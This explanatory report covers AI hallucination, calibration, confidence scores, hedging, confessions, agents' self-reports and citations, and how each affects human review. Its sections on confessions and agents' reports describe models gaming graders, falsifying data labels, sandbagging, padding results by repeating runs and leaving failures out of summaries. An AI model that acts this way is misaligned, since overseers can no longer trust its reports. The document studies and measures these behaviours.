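Gemini 4 Carbon makes far fewer false statements because it leaves more questions open. Better knowledge cannot be the reason, since it also gets fewer questions right. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and Argon's cannot exceed it, so Argon's accuracy can be at most about 56%. Argon must therefore leave at least 42% of the questions unanswered or partly answered, which means users will often not get a full answer.

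Whether this reduces the oversight burden depends on how much work an unanswered question creates. Suppose a user accepts every answer and looks up whatever the model leaves open. Per hundred questions, the user would do 27 more searches with Gemini 4 Carbon than with Claude Fable 5.1, and accept about 17 fewer false answers. Carbon is the better choice if a missed error is worse than about one and a half extra searches. It clearly is in the lawyer's example, where a missed error takes ten hours to undo, but it might not be in a pub quiz.

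Abstention also saves a reviewer from having to find the error. If the memo leaves the notice date blank, the lawyer can see that it needs looking up, whereas a wrong date looks just like a right one. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's own tests, reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview tended to say it was unsure on a difficult set of questions in 12 languages, and that it had the lowest share of wrong answers among the models compared, at 12.1%.

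Artificial Analysis has also adopted stricter marking for legal work. In its version of a test from the legal AI company Harvey, a document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. A developer who wants a high score therefore has little reason to let a model present guesses as fact.

### How far to trust the trend

Companies choose which tests to publish and how to run them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for the model, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch page and found that the figures changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then went back up. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run. A drop of two points would roughly halve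 a rate of 4.2% but have much less effect on a rate of 12.2%. As error rates fall, a test needs more questions to tell the best models apart, and Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford pointed out that the system card did not state how many questions this test had.

The 4.2% probably measures false claims about what the model can do, rather than about the world in general. OpenAI listed it among its alignment results and reported on the same page that Astra was a third as likely as GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities. The two percentages differ by almost exactly that factor, which suggests they measure the same thing. A law firm would be misled if it used the figure as the error rate for legal memos.

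OpenAI publishes each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, so people who choose a faster setting may see more errors. People who choose a cheaper model may also see more, since OpenAI found that its larger models tend to be more factual than its smaller ones. However, OpenAI promised in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that two cheaper models would share Astra's advances in factuality.

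Independent tests, by contrast, can overstate how often models make errors in everyday use. The people who run these tests remove questions that nearly all models can answer, because those questions no longer help to rank them. Artificial Analysis did this in October 2026, and most models' net scores fell although the models had not changed. A test that keeps only difficult questions will continue to show high error rates however reliable models become on easy ones. Claude Fable 5.1 got 22% of the questions wrong, but that figure is therefore a poor guide to its everyday reliability, particularly when it can search the web. Artificial Analysis also found that 86 models scored almost the same on its private questions as on its public ones, which suggests that developers had not trained models on the published answers.

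Whether models appear to improve can depend on the test. OpenAI scores its models on several sets of health questions, using criteria written by doctors and adjusting for answer length. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the score rose from 46.2 to 64.7 on the set for clinicians and from 57.7 to 58.3 on the general set, and stayed at about 95.5 on a third set. OpenAI believes the general set no longer distinguishes well between leading models and recommends the one for clinicians. That may be right, but these scores are not error rates, because a higher score can come from more complete advice as well as from fewer false statements.

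Progress probably also differs between fields. Reasoning errors should fall quickly where developers can check answers automatically, as Wei's argument about verifiable tasks implies, while errors about obscure facts depend on whether a model can find the fact or declines to answer when it cannot. The available figures do not show how large these differences are. Artificial Analysis publishes results by field but scales each field separately, so readers can see which models lead in law or health but not whether models err more in law than in health.

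## Confidence scores that tell reviewers where to look

Confidence scores might help a reviewer find which outputs are wrong, which a lower error rate alone does not do. If wrong answers tend to get low scores, the reviewer can check the low-scoring answers and accept the rest. How much work this saves depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. Scores can be accurate as percentages and still fail to separate them, as when a model that is right 80% of the time gives every answer a score of 80%.

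### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and actual accuracy, so that answers given at 80% are right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers mostly use three measures:

- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** measures calibration. Sort the N answers into groups by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. For each group g, find the gap between the share of answers that are right, acc(g), and the average confidence, conf(g). Then average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the group, n(g): ECE = Σ (n(g)/N) × |acc(g) − conf(g)|. Zero is perfect.
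- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.
- **The Brier score** reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one: Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)². Lower is better.

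Suppose a model assigns 92% confidence to every answer and is right 92% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, and its Brier score looks good, at about 0.07, because errors are rare. But its AUROC is 0.5, so a reviewer with time to check 150 of 1,000 answers can't use the scores to choose which ones.

Some real models come close to this. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested models that graded students' work. Gemini Lite graded 89.5% of it correctly but used only three different confidence values, nearly all close to 100%, and its AUROC was 0.68. Claude Haiku was only slightly more accurate, at 91.7%, but its AUROC was 0.86.

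Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. A developer who has marked some of a model's answers can fit a curve that converts each raw score into a more accurate percentage. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) did this with scores that were too low and cut the ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. The AUROC did not change, because the curve always rises, which keeps the answers in the same order. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that this kind of rescaling cannot improve the trade-off between how many answers a person checks and how many errors get through. Rescaling still makes the scores easier to use, because a reviewer can choose a sensible cut-off knowing that answers scored at 90% are right about 90% of the time.

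### A worked example of selective review

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 80 are wrong. The 150 answers with the lowest confidence contain 64 of the errors, and the reviewer catches 75% of the errors in the answers they check. As in the earlier examples, each check takes 10 minutes and each missed error does 600 minutes of harm.

| Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors missed | Checking time | Total burden |
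|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | 0 minutes | 48,000 minutes |
| 150 at random | 9 | 71 | 1,500 | 44,100 |
| 150 least confident | 48 | 32 | 1,500 | 20,700 |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 10,000 | 22,000 |

A reviewer who checks only the 150 least confident answers misses 32 errors, including 16 in answers they read and 16 in answers they never see. Checking every answer catches 12 more errors but takes nearly seven times as much work.

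Finding those 12 errors takes 8,500 minutes, or about 708 minutes each, compared with 31 minutes for each error among the doubtful answers. Selective review is therefore better as long as the harm from a missed error is less than the value of about 708 minutes of review time. A lawyer whose client could lose a year's rent because of a missed error should read every answer.

The reviewer could also spend some of the saved time checking the 150 doubtful answers more carefully. If they caught 94% of the errors there instead of 75%, they would find 60, as many as by checking every answer. That might be realistic, because 43% of the doubtful answers are wrong, and people who find errors often are less inclined to conclude that an answer has none.

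The example assumes fairly good scores, however. Placing 64 of the 80 errors among the 150 lowest-scored answers requires an AUROC of about 0.85, if the order within each group is random. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published results for factual questions and found that most AUROCs were between 0.70 and 0.85.

Yona and colleagues also simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers along with most of its wrong ones. If a person checked the withheld answers instead, they would have to read about 62 of every 100 answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, they would still have to read about 43.

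### Where the scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. The simplest confidence score is the average of these probabilities, usually on a logarithmic scale. Alves and Vermeersch obtained an AUROC of 0.80 by averaging over the short answer alone, but only 0.64 by averaging over everything the model wrote, including the formatting and a longer explanation. A legal memo has no short answer to average over, and a low probability may mean only that there were several good ways to phrase a sentence.

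Users can also ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, these percentages had an AUROC of just 0.57, and the model used only eight different values across 10,705 answers.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. A model guessing someone's birthday will tend to give different dates. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task for a version that groups answers by meaning. The method multiplies the computation needed, and it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

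A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to predict whether its answer is right. Developers train the probe on answers they have already marked right or wrong. Alves and Vermeersch's probe had the highest AUROC, at 0.88. Customers usually cannot build a probe for a commercial model because they have no access to its activations.

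These differences matter most when the reviewer wants very few errors among the unchecked answers. If 90% of the unchecked answers had to be right, 86% of all answers could skip review with the probe and 72% with token probabilities. If 95% had to be right, the shares fell to 62% and 15%. With stated percentages, no answers could skip review at either level. However, Alves and Vermeersch tested only one small model, mostly on questions whose answers appeared in an accompanying passage. Claude Haiku's result shows that stated percentages can work much better.

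### How training damages and restores calibration

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models judge whether a proposed answer was true and used the probability of the word "true" as the confidence score. Yona and colleagues cite this work as evidence that modern models contain well-calibrated confidence signals. But OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that post-training, the stage that turns a model into an assistant, had damaged GPT-4's calibration.

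Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, attribute part of this damage to reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers and so encourages guessing. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence q with each answer, and changed the reward to:

reward = r − (q − r)²

Here r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81, and a wrong answer at 10% loses only 0.01. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right, and it is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Rewarding calibration alone would not work, because a model could earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

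Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
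|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Rewarded for calibration too | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets the error remained large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers. The confidence scores' ability to separate correct from incorrect answers rose from chance to just under 0.70, which would still leave a reviewer with a lot to read.

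A reviewer who chose between scores by their ECE could easily choose the wrong one. On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model rewarded only for right answers had an ECE of 0.36, far worse than the 0.03 achieved with the new reward, but their AUROC of 0.72 was slightly better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trained small models with a different method, and all of them reached an AUROC of about 0.75.

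### Whether stronger models discriminate better

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions, provides the longest public record of calibration in leading models. Each model gives a confidence score with every answer. The published calibration error is similar to ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so large gaps count for more.

OpenAI's o1 got 8% of the questions right with an average confidence of 93%, and its calibration error was 83 percentage points. Its successor, o3, got 20% right with an average confidence of 55%, and its error was only 34 points. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) replaced o3's confidence scores with random numbers between 0 and 100 and got an error of 36 points, which was not significantly worse. Most of o3's improvement came from stating lower confidence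 in general. Its confidence averaged only 84% on school mathematics problems, although it solved 97% of them.

Accuracy has since risen much further, but calibration has improved unevenly. In November 2026, the most accurate model on Scale Labs' leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* answered 55% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39. The next two each answered about 46% correctly, with calibration errors of 20 and 51. These errors probably exaggerate overconfidence in ordinary use, because the organisers accepted only questions that leading models at the time had failed to answer correctly. Neither accuracy nor calibration error measures whether a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

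A model's calibration can improve even if its confidence scores get no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model that always reports 93% confidence is off by 85 points when it gets 8% of questions right, and by 13 points when it gets 80% right. Shen found this pattern in 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Typical stated confidence was between 80% and 100% at every size, so calibration improved simply because accuracy rose towards it. Gemma3-12B answered 89% of a set of science questions correctly, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07, but its confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.51). The largest models did a little better, with AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.66.

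Other comparisons support the optimistic claim more. *BAS* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones tended to give confidence scores more useful for decisions, with several exceptions. In *SELFDOUBT* (2026), one method's AUROC rose from 0.77 with a 4-billion-parameter model to 0.84 with a 120-billion-parameter one. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) measured 0.92 for GPT-5, the highest of the models it could score. But GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.87, higher than the more accurate GPT-4.1 mini at 0.79, and each model answered only 108 questions.

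Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are also mixed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. Newer models were better calibrated, but their discrimination improved on only one set. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which also covered 15 models, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

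AUROC is also an imperfect way to compare a strong model with a weak one, because the two get different questions wrong. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges this problem and uses AUROC only because its models' accuracy stayed about the same. If a new model learns the answers to the questions its predecessor was unsure about, most of its remaining errors will be confident ones. AUROC may then fall even though the reviewer has fewer errors to catch.

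The confidence scores of larger, more accurate models tend to be better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but not reliably enough for a reviewer to assume that a new model's scores are better than the old one's. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, rather than from identifying which facts they lack. Storing more facts still saves checking time, because a model with fewer errors needs less review to reach a given standard even if its AUROC stays the same.

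### Confident errors

Under selective review, the overall detection rate is the share of errors that the scores flag multiplied by the share of flagged errors that the reviewer catches. In the worked example, that is 80% × 75%, or 60%. A more skilled reviewer could raise the second figure but would still miss the 16 errors among the high-confidence answers, which nobody reads. Errors that come from missing information, such as an unseen lease amendment, are especially likely to get high confidence scores.

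Suppose a better model gets 42 answers wrong instead of 80, but only 12 of the 42 errors are among the 150 least confident answers. The reviewer catches nine of the 12 and misses three, and the other 30 are never reviewed. The error rate has almost halved, but the number of missed errors has risen from 32 to 33.

Models differ widely in how often their confident answers are wrong. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested models that give a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave a probability of at least 90% to 979 answers, of which 26 were wrong. Solar Decide gave a probability that high to 1,017 answers, of which 110 were wrong. A hospital that accepted all such answers without review would have about as many answers left to check with either model, but would miss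 more than four times as many errors with Solar Decide.

Alves and Vermeersch recommend that people also check a sample of the high-confidence answers. In the worked example, a random 50 of the 850 confident answers would contain about one error, so the sample would prevent little harm directly. But if the error rate among those answers had risen to 10%, the sample would contain about five errors, and the reviewer would probably notice that something had changed.

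### When the questions change

Reviewers have to choose a confidence score below which they will check answers, usually based on past answers they know to be right or wrong. That cut-off may not work on different questions. Alves and Vermeersch trained their probe mainly on one set of questions and applied it to six others. With the same cut-off, the share of wrong answers among those that would skip review rose from 5% to 12%.

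The probe still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83, down from 0.88. But the model got only 65% of the new questions right, compared with 81% before, and the scores had shifted. Even with a new cut-off chosen to restore 95% accuracy, only 21% of answers could skip review, compared with 62% on the original questions. With every other method in the study, at most 0.4% of answers could skip review.

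A firm that sets its cut-off using lease memos and then applies it to employment contracts could have the same problem. The extra errors would be among the answers that nobody reads, so the firm would have to mark a new sample to detect them.

Strict guarantees require many marked answers. To be 95% sure that the error rate above a cut-off fixed in advance is below 5%, a reviewer needs to check at least 59 randomly chosen answers from above the cut-off and find no errors. For a limit of 1%, they need 299. Shen used 200 marked questions for each task to look for cut-offs that would keep the error rate within a given limit. Only three of 22 combinations of model and task qualified at a limit of 20%, and none at 10%. One model qualified to answer 99.8% of the science questions without review, but it got 92% of them right anyway, and its confidence scores set almost none aside for review. The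 guarantee also assumes that future questions resemble the marked ones.

On unfamiliar tasks, confidence scores can steer reviewers away from errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify a teenager's writing. For five of the six, confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher on wrong answers. With the Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o models, a reviewer who checked only the least confident answers would have found fewer errors than one who picked answers at random.

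## Admissions of doubt and error, and how people read them

Most people who use a language model never see a confidence score. They read what the model writes and judge from the wording how far to trust it. If a model writes a lease memo for a lawyer and the notice date is doubtful, the lawyer will find out only if the model assigns the date a low confidence, the model expresses that doubt in the memo, and the lawyer takes the wording as a reason to check.

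### Putting doubt into words

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models 284 multiple-choice questions between June and November 2023. The models expressed confidence or doubt in only 5% of their answers when given just the question, and in 65% when asked to say how sure they were.

Even then, confident phrases were more common than hedges. Across all the prompts other than the plain question, 20% of answers contained a phrase such as "I'm certain" and 14% contained a hedge. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Hedged answers were therefore less likely to be right, but a reviewer who accepted every confident answer would still have been wrong nearly half the time.

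Zhou and colleagues traced this habit to training on human ratings. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, models without this training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and models with it did the reverse. They also examined an open reward model, a program that predicts which answer raters will prefer. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident openings 0.82 and hedged openings −1.86.

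The raters themselves had a much milder preference. In the data used to train that reward model, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. This may have been reasonable, since a rater who can see that an answer is right will find it more useful without a hedge. But a model trained on such choices learns to leave out hedges even when it is wrong.

### How people read the words

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers convey to readers. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and its usual explanation, but not the model's own probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The table compares how well the participants' estimates and the model's probabilities separated right answers from wrong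 ones, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Participants' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were fairly informative, but very little of that information reached participants. Given one right answer and one wrong one, participants would have rated the wrong one higher about 40% of the time. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, which Steyvers and colleagues gave to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because Steyvers and colleagues had deliberately included many that the models were unsure about.

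In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long, with a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5, some were short, and some gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Participants' trust rose with the stated confidence, as it should, but it also rose with length. The longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the answer and statement of confidence alone). Both figures are low partly because the experiment assigned the wording without regard to the model's actual confidence. The effect of length still matters for the lawyer's memo, because four pages of reasoning can make a wrong notice date more convincing than a one-line reply would.

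Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For all three models, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Over the whole study, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. A warning about the notice date is more useful to a lawyer, who can open the lease and check.

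Most answers people read express no level of confidence, and Zhou and colleagues found that people treat such answers as certain. They told 25 people that an AI agent was answering questions about obscure capital cities, and showed them only the opening words of each answer. Participants relied on the agent about 90% of the time when the opening was confident, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. When the opening was just "The answer is", they relied on the agent about as often as when it claimed to be sure.

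Zhou and colleagues next had new groups of 25 play 50 rounds each, with feedback after every round. Participants scored a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin's wording always matched its accuracy, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, five of Marvin's first 20 answers were confident but wrong. Participants made the right choice in 76% of those 20 rounds and in only 86% of the next 30, although Marvin's wording was reliable by then. In a third group, Marvin hedged on five of its first 20 answers even though they were right. Participants did worse at first, at 66%, but recovered to 98%, so false confidence hurt their choices for longer than false doubt did. The groups were small, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to screen out people who weren't trying.

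It may also matter whether a hedge is in the first person. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, and some of these people had help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine hedged in the first person, as in the title, people agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers, though they still accepted some of its mistakes. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, so it is uncertain whether they help.

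None of these studies tested people on a model released after 2024. The results about readers may still hold, because Marvin and the search engine were invented, so the findings do not depend on what any real model could do. The results about how often models hedge are more likely to be out of date. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) offers a way to repeat those measurements. It had a language model write each answer at several levels of confidence, from certainty to refusal, and had people annotate the results. Researchers can use such annotations to judge how confident a new model's phrases sound.

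### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to also write a separate report on their own answers. After the model answers, another message asks for a "confession", in which the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

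In OpenAI's example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model incorrectly labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)", which could fool a grader that counts poorly. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training should favour honesty in confessions even if the grader is easy to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing by a trick, so the trick earns more reward on average. In the confession, denying the trick might also work 50% of the time. But it is easy for the model to show how the trick worked and for the grader to confirm it. If the grader accepts an honest admission more than 50% of the time, admitting the trick earns more on average than denying it.

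In one test, OpenAI trained a model with a deliberately weak grader. As the model learned to fool the grader with its answers, its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures.

The argument is weaker when the model can predict which faults the grader will overlook. To check a report that nothing went wrong, the grader has to check the answer, so a false report is no easier to catch than the original error.

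OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and gave it tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI describes it, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. The share of violations it failed to admit therefore depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

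OpenAI's announcement shows false admissions in a chart but gives no average for them. Barak and colleagues report that when the model had not misbehaved, it mostly said so or did not raise the matter, both before and after training. Training made more difference when the model had misbehaved, making it more likely to admit that it had failed to meet an objective and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

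The exception was a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The trained model appeared to confess less often on this test, though most of the apparent misses were borderline because the model admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a high score. Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to automated monitors that look for influences on a model's behaviour. In many cases these monitors did worse than monitors that read the model's written reasoning, though confessions helped in some. A confession answers a fixed set of questions, so it may not reveal a problem nobody asked about.

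OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept. Its main weakness for human oversight is that it misses some errors. Almost all the failures to confess occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. The lawyer might learn from a confession that the model never opened two of the six decisions it cited, which would save time. But a confession is much less likely to reveal that the notice date is wrong because of an amendment the model has not seen.

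### Agents' reports on their own work

An AI agent can work for hours and then hand over a one-page summary. If the summary is reliable, the reviewer can skip most of the record of what the agent did.

Some developers now measure how truthful these summaries are. OpenAI gave its models tasks that would normally need a web search but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message 77.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The results published at launch showed only a tenfold gap between the two, so the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the version of the test. In coding tasks designed to provoke false reports, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol misrepresented its work about an eighth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions against deception it includes in its own products,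 so rates in ordinary use should be lower.

OpenAI also replayed about 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. An automated monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 13.6% of the tasks with Astra and 19.5% with Sol. These flags cover many kinds of behaviour, so the share of tasks with a misleading report must be smaller. However, OpenAI gives overstated confidence and overstated success as typical examples.

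A model does not always tell the truth when asked directly. For OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated its false claims or withheld a correction. Apollo did not regard the low rate as strong evidence of good behaviour, because Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. The improvement has not been steady either, since the later GPT-6.2 models more often left known obstacles out of their reports.

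*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder case. Owen and Bye's research group, Epoch AI, gave 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to each of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. After adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

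Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance variation would eventually produce a better score. Both acknowledged in their work records that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or borrowed from existing work.

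Owen and Bye say that the write-ups were not directly untrue. A reviewer who checked them sentence by sentence might have found nothing to correct, because the fault was in what they left out. The missing information was in the models' reasoning but not in the summary, so the researchers had to check every result themselves. The problem persisted in later models. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably learned about in training, and did not mention where the idea came from.

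This was a single, unusually difficult task. An honest summary would have reported failure or very little progress, so the agents had more to leave out than an agent that has fixed a bug. But people are most likely to need an accurate report when the work has gone badly.

### False alarms and hedging everywhere

A model could avoid ever being confidently wrong by hedging every sentence. To see how much of a lawyer's time this would take, suppose 100 memos contain 2,000 claims, of which 20 are wrong. The lawyer checks only the claims that carry a warning, which takes three minutes per claim. As before, each missed error takes up 600 minutes.

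| Warnings | Claims flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | Checking time | Total burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 minutes | 12,000 minutes |
| Few | 60 | 12 | 8 | 180 | 4,980 |
| Many, lawyer checks all | 600 | 18 | 2 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Many, lawyer checks a random third | 600 | 6 | 14 | 600 | 9,000 |
| On every claim, lawyer checks all | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

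With 60 warnings, one in five points to an error. With 600, only three in a hundred do, but the extra warnings are still worthwhile if the lawyer checks them all. Checking them takes another 1,620 minutes and finds six more errors, or 270 minutes per error. The shorter list would be better if a missed error led to less than 270 minutes of extra work.

The usefulness of the longer list also depends on the lawyer's patience. A lawyer who finds nothing wrong behind 97 out of 100 warnings may start to skip them, and would have to follow up at least 78% of the 600 warnings to do better than with the 60. If every claim carries a warning, or the memo has only a general disclaimer at the foot of the page, the lawyer can't tell which claims are more doubtful and has to check the whole memo.

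In the game Zhou and colleagues ran, people recovered quickly from unnecessary hedges, which suggests that a few false alarms do little lasting harm. But the players found out after every round whether they had chosen well. A lawyer who ignores a warning about a contract's notice date may not find out whether that was a mistake until the client tries to end the contract.

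## Cited sources

A warning can direct a lawyer to a doubtful claim, but the lawyer still has to check whether the claim is true. Citations are supposed to shorten that work by letting the lawyer compare the claim with a single document instead of searching the law for anything that bears on it.

Suppose an open search takes s minutes, a comparison takes c minutes, and a share q of the citations hold up. When a citation fails, the lawyer has to do the search after all, so the average time per claim is:

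c + (1 − q) × s

Citations save time whenever q, the share that hold up, is greater than c/s, the time a comparison takes divided by the time a search takes. If a comparison takes five minutes and a search takes 30, more than one in six citations must hold up. Checking a claim takes 12.5 minutes on average if three quarters of the citations hold up, and 23 minutes if only 40% do. Even poor citations therefore help a lawyer who was going to check the claim anyway, but they do harm when the lawyer accepts a claim because it has a citation.

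The formula assumes that the comparison exposes every bad citation, which is too optimistic. Citations fail in three ways, and some failures take much longer to find than others.

| What is wrong | How a reviewer finds out | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | Open the link or search for the title | A minute or less, or none if software does it |
| The source exists but does not support the claim | Read the relevant passage | Several minutes, or longer for a court judgment |
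| The source supports the claim but is unrepresentative or wrong | Compare it with other sources | As long as an open search |

For example, a decision may support the memo's point exactly and still be useless because a higher court later overruled it. The lawyer will not learn this by reading the decision.

Some bad citations also look correct when quickly compared with their source. In *Differences in link hallucination and source comprehension across different large language models*, Caulfield examined a US government report that cited a trial of treatments for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The report said the trial found that stimulants helped for only 14 months. In the trial, some of the children took stimulants under close supervision for 14 months and did better than children in ordinary care, most of whom took lower doses. After the supervision ended, the groups came to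 take their medicine about equally regularly, and by three years their symptoms were similar. Because the groups' treatment had also become similar, this result can't show that stimulants stop working. Caulfield asked seven models from 2025 whether the trial supported the claim, and only OpenAI's o3 explained most of the problem.

### How often sources support the claims

Developers first trained models to cite sources partly to help the people who rated the answers. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT searched the web and collected quotations so raters could judge an answer without researching the question themselves. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) showed a word-for-word quotation with each answer. Its developers warned that a claim can have supporting evidence and still be false.

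Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers of four early AI search engines. Citations fully supported only about 52% of the sentences, and about 75% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Answers that seemed more useful tended to have less accurate citations.

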